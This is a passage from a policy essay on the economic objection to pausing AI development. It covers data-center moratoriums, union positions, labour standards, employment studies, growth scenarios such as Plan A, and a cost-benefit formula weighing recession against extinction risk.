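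New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill in June, although the IBEW had urged legislators to reject it. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul instead imposed a pause by executive order, the first statewide moratorium in the country. According to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026), the state is supposed to use the pause to write rules that protect electricity customers and the environment. EC&M describes the order as less definitive than the bill. Union pressure may have helped soften the measure but did not prevent a pause.

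The construction industry said the work would go to other states. The New York Building Congress's *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) put the jobs at stake in the "tens of thousands". It gives no source or time period for that figure and does not estimate how many of the projects would have gone ahead. Developers often ask to connect far more projects to the grid than they build. The order withheld permits for proposed data centers, so it did not stop work at sites already under construction.

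Republicans sometimes restricted data centers too. Weeks after Hochul's order, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had long recruited data centers, paused new grid connections until the state completed an audit, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*.

### Local votes and the November elections

Unions had less success with voters than with legislators. Levy reports that union members in Joliet, Illinois, sat in the front row of a council meeting with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs". In November, nearly 80% of Joliet's voters chose to restrict data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

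On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings on large industrial projects. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, with 76% and 77% in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

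Many of the measures only capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, so some reports exaggerated when they said that nearly all these places had banned data centers. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. The votes therefore threatened future construction much more than existing jobs.

People who could lose work usually care most about a halt, but a data center's neighbours also have a lot to lose. Someone who lives next to a site may face noise for decades, while the people who build it can come from anywhere in the region and leave when it is finished. Unions also have more influence over a legislature than over a whole town's voters, because they can bargain with legislators over a bill's wording and withhold support at the next election.

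Timing may also have mattered. The union victories in Colorado, Illinois and Pennsylvania came before June, and public opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to a poll that Jacobin cites. Technology companies were also lobbying, so the failure of bills can't be attributed to unions alone. Sundberg reports that a data-center bill failed in the Washington State Senate in 2026 after heavy lobbying by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

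State politicians quickly came to support moratoriums as opposition to data centers grew. When New Mexico legislators proposed one in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December, governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office. House budget committee chair Nathan Small, an early backer of the state's best-known data-center project, also supported a moratorium. In Arizona, Democrats won full control of the state government and planned to take up a moratorium in January (Boan, *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*).

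In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger proposed stricter rules for data centers but no pause. Heckt's *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium* reports that environmental groups wanted the state to stop issuing permits while legislators debated her plan. Virginia has more than 400 data centers and about 280 more planned or proposed, so it has more construction work and tax revenue to lose than other states, which may partly explain why she didn't propose a pause.

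### Wage and training standards in place of a ban

The usual compromise lets construction continue and improves workers' terms. A prevailing-wage rule makes contractors pay the standard local rate for each trade. A project labor agreement is a contract that unions and contractors sign before hiring begins, setting pay and conditions for the whole project and usually including a promise not to strike. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, a Michigan bill would deny data centers special electricity rates unless they paid prevailing wages, trained registered apprentices and had a project labor agreement or another union contract.

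Measures that set labour conditions for data centers tend to pass more easily than restrictions. New Jersey legislators quickly approved a bill that ties tax breaks to wage or labour conditions, after a carpenters' union lobbied for it. Other New Jersey bills, on energy and costs, had little chance without labour's support. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro worked with union leaders to write proposed standards that include at least 200 construction jobs for each project. Twelve other states already attach wage or labour requirements to tax incentives, according to Plautz.

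These standards do not guarantee work for local people. Maryland legislators removed a local-hiring requirement from a data-center bill before passing it. The standards also do little about water or power unless legislators add separate rules.

The compromise can make a real halt harder to achieve. Union members benefit from a wage standard only if companies build, so each agreement gives unions another reason to oppose a moratorium. Settling residents' complaints has a similar effect. Brian Strawberry, an economist at the consultancy FMI, told EC&M that the next data centers would bring their own power and that developers would settle water, noise and tax terms before breaking ground. If developers do this, many residents may drop their objections, and people whose main concern is AI risk will lose most of their allies.

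A pause and labour standards can go together. San Jose's leaders proposed to stop approving data centers until the city had adopted new rules, including requirements for a prevailing wage and a skilled workforce, according to CBS News' *San Jose may pause data center approvals*. The council was due to vote on the rules within weeks, so workers would not have to wait long. The Sanders bill also promises good union jobs after its moratorium, but those jobs depend on Congress passing several laws that would be hard to pass, so an electrician with a mortgage can't rely on them.

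Local moratoriums are also a poor way to slow AI, because developers can build elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that after one project met resistance in Memphis, its developer moved it just across the state line, and argues for a national pause partly for this reason. A county that refuses a data center gives up jobs and tax revenue, but the country may lose hardly any of either. A national moratorium would limit computing power far more but would also eliminate far more construction work, so the job-loss objection is strongest against the kind of moratorium that would slow AI most.

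Supporters of a national moratorium could offer to pay the construction workers who lose work. If a third of the $59 billion a year spent on data-center buildings goes to wages, full pay for everyone on those sites would cost about $20 billion a year. This rough estimate leaves out people who install servers or work for suppliers, but the cost could also be lower because many workers would find other jobs.

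The government could also give union workers something else to build. This should be easier than converting an arms factory, because electricians and pipefitters already move between hospitals, factories and power stations. The IBEW asks for more investment in substations, power lines and energy storage. Residents who are angry about their electricity bills might support that too, if they didn't have to pay for it. To win over the unions, the government would need the money and permits ready before the data-center work stopped.

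## How advocates of an AI pause answer the economic objection

Advocates of an AI pause usually accept that it would have costs. PauseAI, an international volunteer group that wants governments to halt frontier development, acknowledges in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that campaigners must balance the risks of AI against the costs of pausing. In reply to the economic objection, advocates argue that AI threatens more jobs than a pause would, that people could keep using existing AI, that a country can recover from a slump but not from extinction, and that governments could look after the people who lose out.

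These replies can conflict. For example, the more useful existing AI is, the more jobs it is likely to take during a pause.

### AI as the bigger threat to jobs

PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* is aimed at lawyers, teachers, drivers and others whose work AI companies hope to automate. The group's local chapters collect workers' stories and look for allies among unions, health workers and the creative industries. They demand a halt to the most dangerous AI systems until the builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. PauseAI says its effort is "not a campaign to save any one job".

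A safe model that could do every office job would pass that test, so the pause might end just as the threat to jobs became most serious. A union that supported the pause to protect its members would need another condition for ending it, such as the one about displaced workers in the Sanders data-center bill.

Some people in the labour movement worry about more than wages. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who supports a pause, told People's World that "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power" (*Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*). Workers can strike because their employer needs them. If AI does the work, they lose that power even if the government replaces all their pay.

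The strongest numbers for this reply come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the model by Jones and colleagues. In its extreme scenario, American unemployment reaches 12% by 2030, white-collar employment falls by more than a fifth and white-collar pay falls by more than 10%, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*. The economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' share of income drops from about 60% to 45%. Sixty percent of the smaller economy and 45% of the larger one are both about $20 trillion, so workers as a group would earn no more than they would without AI.

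An opponent of a pause can answer that the government could tax the extra $11 trillion of output and share the revenue, which would leave workers better off than a pause would. That is possible, but workers would have to trust future governments to do this after losing much of their bargaining power.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result for the long run. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Wages settle above zero, at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

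### What employment records show so far

People's World reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) describes the same jobs as "exposed" to AI, a much weaker claim. For the United States, Goldman's economists expected AI to replace 7% of employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

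The best-known evidence of actual harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare jobs highly exposed to AI with less exposed jobs at the same employers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the others, while employment of older workers in those jobs held steady or grew.

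Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found something similar in the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than laying more off.

AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing jobs within the same employer accounts for problems that affected the whole company, but not for a slump in demand for one occupation, such as programming.

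Other studies found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they reported that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. Neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though firms seemed to be hiring fewer young people.

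These results are compatible because a firm that stops recruiting graduates may not cut anyone's pay or hours, and graduates who never get hired are a small part of the labour market. Layoff counts also suggest a modest effect. People's World puts American job losses attributed to AI or related technology at about 37,000 between January and September 2025, while employers lay off millions of people every quarter.

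So far, few established workers seem to have lost their jobs to AI, but it may have made it harder for young people to start a career. A pause in 2023 would have protected few jobs by 2025. This is weaker evidence about the effects of a pause now, because the models in those studies were much less capable than those of late 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

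### The jobs that a pause would not protect

A pause on stronger models would protect only jobs that existing models cannot do. An employer could still automate a call centre during the pause with a model it had already bought. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts this difficulty in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He expects far fewer jobs to disappear entirely if governments prevent superintelligence, but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a number of years.

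How many jobs a pause would save depends on how much existing models can affect the economy. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he thinks AI frozen at its 2026 level would still change the economy about as much as the internet did, but over 20 years. The modest path in the Anthropic model also assumes an effect comparable to the internet's, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. The table gives the model's figures for 2030 in 2025 prices, with the modest path as a rough guide to a freeze.

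| Path | US output | Gain over an economy without AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | About a tenth of a point higher |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | About 4.6 to 5% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 12% |

If AI would otherwise follow the extreme path, a pause would leave roughly 12 million fewer Americans unemployed in 2030. Ending the building boom could raise unemployment by far less, about 0.3 points or half a million people by Furman's estimates. If AI would otherwise follow the substantial path, a pause might lower unemployment by half a point or less. Job losses from AI and from a pause would then be similar in size, and a campaigner could no longer say with confidence that AI threatens more jobs.

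The scenarios leave out robots that could do manual work. Automation might also go further under a freeze than the modest path assumes, since employers are still learning to use existing models. Even so, slower automation is easier on workers, for the same reasons that a phase-out is easier on them than a cancellation.

### A large industry without superintelligence

According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all the AI now in use would stay legal under the group's proposed halt. Companies could keep selling finished models while training stopped. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

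Aguirre argues in detail that the AI industry could still prosper. He would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Developers could build what he calls "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of those qualities or has it only to a limited degree. For example, a program that plays one game better than any human is capable but narrow, and a small chatbot is general but not very capable. Systems that combine two of the qualities would need close supervision.

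Aguirre argues that under this rule, companies would still need huge numbers of chips to train and run smaller models. They would compete to make those models better and more specialised instead of bigger. Biologists and physicists could use them to speed up research, so society would still get most of the benefits it wants from AI. Aguirre concedes that some cures for diseases would come later, which he calls "a real cost", but adds that people could still build superintelligence later if they learn to do it safely.

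The "enormous industry" Aguirre describes could still be much smaller than the one investors are paying for, and he does not estimate its sales or employment. The category of AI he would permit has also become harder to define since commercial agents began to combine all three qualities to some extent. If regulators decided that those agents were too autonomous, businesses would lose tools they already use.

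The promise that existing AI would bring growth also depends on what the pause covers. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation, but only with more data-center capacity. That is a good answer to the economic objection for advocates who want to limit training, but it doesn't help those who also want to stop data-center construction.

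### Plan A's forecast of rapid growth

The most ambitious answer is that a slowdown could bring faster growth than any country has ever had. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, nearly six times the annual rate on Anthropic's extreme path. Countries then agree that their economies will at most double each year, and they enforce this by limiting computing power and letting companies trade permits to use it.

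Income from the permits pays for the Citizen's Dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with almost half today. The plan therefore replaces wages instead of protecting jobs, and it does not answer Krueger's concern about workers losing power.

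Plan A is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project describes its effects in the scenario as predictions, so the growth figures are best judged as forecasts. The figures depend on AI matching the best human experts, robots building factories and homes very quickly, and governments cooperating. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

Most of the growth under Plan A comes from models stronger than today's. Companies resume training after a first pause and stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Campaigners can cite the plan as evidence that a supervised slowdown need not prevent growth, but not as evidence that a freeze at the 2026 level would bring similar growth, because Kokotajlo compares that case to the internet.

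Plan A would also make data centers harder to finance. If the agreement broke down, governments would destroy the data centers built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra chips to race ahead. Lenders would therefore want a higher return or a government promise to cover the loss.

### Barnett's warning about halting growth

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks advocates of a pause cannot remain in favour of economic growth for long. They usually say they support technology in general and make one exception for AI. But simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human workers would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then drive nearly all growth, so stopping it would stop most improvements in living standards. Barnett compares this to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among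 many but later inventions would depend on it.

One reply is that existing models could still produce faster growth as companies put them into robots. Barnett doubts this, because many proposals would restrict chips, and robots need a lot of computing power to learn, often by practising in simulations. The reply is stronger if a pause limits the largest training runs than if it limits chips.

Barnett's argument also relies on growth that has not happened yet. Furman estimates that the AI boom had raised American output by only 0.6% by late 2026. If Barnett is right about the future, a pause will become more expensive every year, so anyone who expects to need one has a reason to want it early. A temporary halt would also only delay the growth he expects, unless the halt became permanent.

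Some economists expect AI to contribute much less. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), by an Oxford academic, says AI could greatly increase productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but not in work such as construction and elderly care. The first three make up about 20% of the American economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. The article presents this as a small gain, but spread over ten years it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the current American rate. Even this sceptical estimate implies that a long halt to AI would be expensive, though existing models might deliver part of the gain.

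Advocates of a pause recognise the danger of such losses. The Astral Codex Ten blogger, who supports Plan A, calls preventing technological progress one of the worst bets in history and says preventing too much of it can trap civilisations in pessimism. The blogger still supports a slowdown because of the risk of extinction.

### Weighing a slump against extinction

A country can recover from a 3% fall in output but not from extinction, although some workers who lose their jobs may never fully recover. If a pause shortened the lives of two million workers by 1.5 years each, the top of Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate for displaced men in Pennsylvania, they would lose three million years in total. That would be a serious harm, but a 0.02% chance of killing every American would cause about the same expected loss, if each has 40 years left to live.

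A simple formula can compare the costs more generally. Let *p* be the probability of extinction from AI without a pause, *r* the share of that risk that a pause would remove, *V* the value of the lives at stake and *C* the cost of the pause. The pause is worth its cost if

p × r × V > C

American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A recession that cut output by 3% for three years would cost about $3 trillion. A pause that caused such a recession would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to justify the loss. If the pause instead gave up about $10 trillion a year for five years, the annual difference between Anthropic's extreme and modest paths, it would have to reduce the risk by about 1.5 points.

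The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes a harm of delay that economic output does not measure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. About 0.76% of everyone alive dies each year. If a successful superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting.

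The table shows what share of the risk a pause would have to remove in each case. The 5% and 14% columns use the median and mean answers from AI researchers in a survey that PauseAI's FAQ cites. The survey is several years old and asked about very bad outcomes such as extinction. Safety specialists gave an average of 30%, but their answers ranged from 2% to 97%, and people who fear AI are more likely to enter that field.

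| Cost of the pause (illustrative) | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession costing $3 trillion | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Lost growth worth $50 trillion | Cannot be worth it | 29% | 11% |
| One-year delay in ending all deaths | 76% | 15% | 5% |
| Ten-year delay in ending all deaths | Cannot be worth it | Cannot be worth it | 54% |

A recession alone is therefore a weak reason to reject a pause, unless the risk from AI is tiny or a pause would hardly reduce it. Losing very rapid growth or years of medical progress is a much stronger one. People who expect the greatest benefits from AI have the most to lose from a pause, but many of them also think AI is especially dangerous.

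*r* is the hardest to estimate, because no government has ever paused frontier AI. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. By those estimates, the plan would remove at least 70% of the risk. Someone who thinks companies would move abroad or into secret military projects might put *r* at zero or below, in which case no economic cost would be justified.

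The formula also has a weakness that favours campaigners. Because *V* is so large, reducing the risk by 0.01 points would justify spending $340 billion. Anyone who claimed that a technology had a small chance of causing extinction could use the same reasoning to stop it. The estimate of *p* therefore needs good evidence, and a survey of opinions is limited evidence.

Barnett would also question *V*. He argues that human extinction would not end everything valuable, because he expects most future lives to be digital. But the $3,400 trillion counts only Americans alive today, so even someone who shares his view of the future would have to give those Americans' deaths a lot of weight.

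### Bostrom's case for a short pause at most

Bostrom's own model favours developing superintelligence fairly soon. Suppose people now have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they would live another 1,400, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, launching gives people a longer expected life when

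(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In this argument, launching superintelligence now gives people alive today a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%. Because the alternative is never launching, this is an argument against a permanent ban, not a temporary pause. It also counts only people already alive. Someone who cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all future lives as well.

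When Bostrom accounts for safety improving over time, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, but longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. That would avoid halting investment early, but by Barnett's reasoning the economy might depend much more on AI by the time the pause began.

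Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could go wrong. He worries that people would lose hope for the future and see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would cause more conflict. In the formula, a recession could then lower *r* as well as raise *C*, because governments in conflict would find it harder to keep an agreement. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how likely it is. Countries prospered before frontier AI existed, and most estimates so far of an AI downturn fall short of a recession.

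Lost investment could also make a pause hard to end. Investors would put their money elsewhere, chipmakers would cancel new factories, and researchers would take other jobs. The companies that wanted to resume would be smaller and have less political influence. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban that nobody had formally chosen.

American nuclear power shows how hard it can be to restart an industry. After decades with almost no new reactors, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. AI companies would probably recover faster from a training pause, because they would still run data centers and sell models. They also raised most of their current funding within a few years, so investors might return quickly if they expected large profits. A halt to both training and construction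 would be much harder to reverse.

### Paying for a pause

Several people who worry about AI have proposed ways to support workers, mainly those who lose their jobs to AI. Aguirre suggests a universal basic income and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on company shares. Congress could pass the tax before job losses made an agreement urgent.

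An index like this could also cover people who lose work because of a pause. It would pay out when jobs disappeared, whatever the cause, so officials would not have to decide why each person was laid off. But a tax on shares would raise the least money after a pause made share prices fall. Plan A's permits have the same weakness, because companies would pay little for them if they were not expanding. To compensate people for a pause, a government would need to set the money aside during the boom.

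Notice periods would help some workers more than others. American law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it exempts workers hired for a particular construction project. A sudden government order can also excuse an employer from giving full notice. Congress would have to change these rules to protect workers in an abrupt pause. If it delayed the whole pause instead, companies could rush through large training runs before it began. Congress could prevent this by stopping those runs immediately and letting builders finish sites already under construction.

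AI researchers need money less than almost anyone else a halt would affect. Paying 20,000 of them $1 million a year would cost $20 billion, about as much as full pay for everyone building data centers, and voters would probably resent it. Offering them other research would suit them better, as the United States did for its nuclear weapons laboratories. They could study how to control AI or build devices for inspecting data centers. In the 1990s, the United States and other countries also paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Governments would have a similar reason to employ AI researchers, though the work would also keep them ready to resume AI development.

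Public agencies could use some of the computing power that a training pause left idle. Aguirre proposes a national programme of scientific research with AI, run by the Department of Energy and the government's main science and health research agencies. This resembles the conversion of Fort Detrick to cancer research. The programme could keep data centers in business, but much of the money would go to their owners and lenders, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used a scientific project to train a forbidden model. Kokotajlo suggests a milder rule under which companies would use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. This would slow research without leaving the chips idle.

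Builders would mainly need temporary pay and public work. Installing inspection equipment would provide only a little of that work. Plan A puts the initial cost of the equipment at less than $10 billion, under a fifth of what companies spend on data-center buildings in a year.

A programme for American workers would not help chip suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, so they would need a different arrangement. Plan A offers other countries data centers on their territory, access to the best models and a share of future wealth. The Astral Codex Ten blogger calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, but a country that makes essential chips could demand more. Paying across borders has a precedent. Since the early 1990s, rich countries have contributed to a fund that helps factories in poorer countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Taiwan and South Korea are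 rich, so they might prefer guaranteed orders to aid. Chips with built-in inspection devices would be an obvious product to order, provided the pause still allowed companies to replace old chips.
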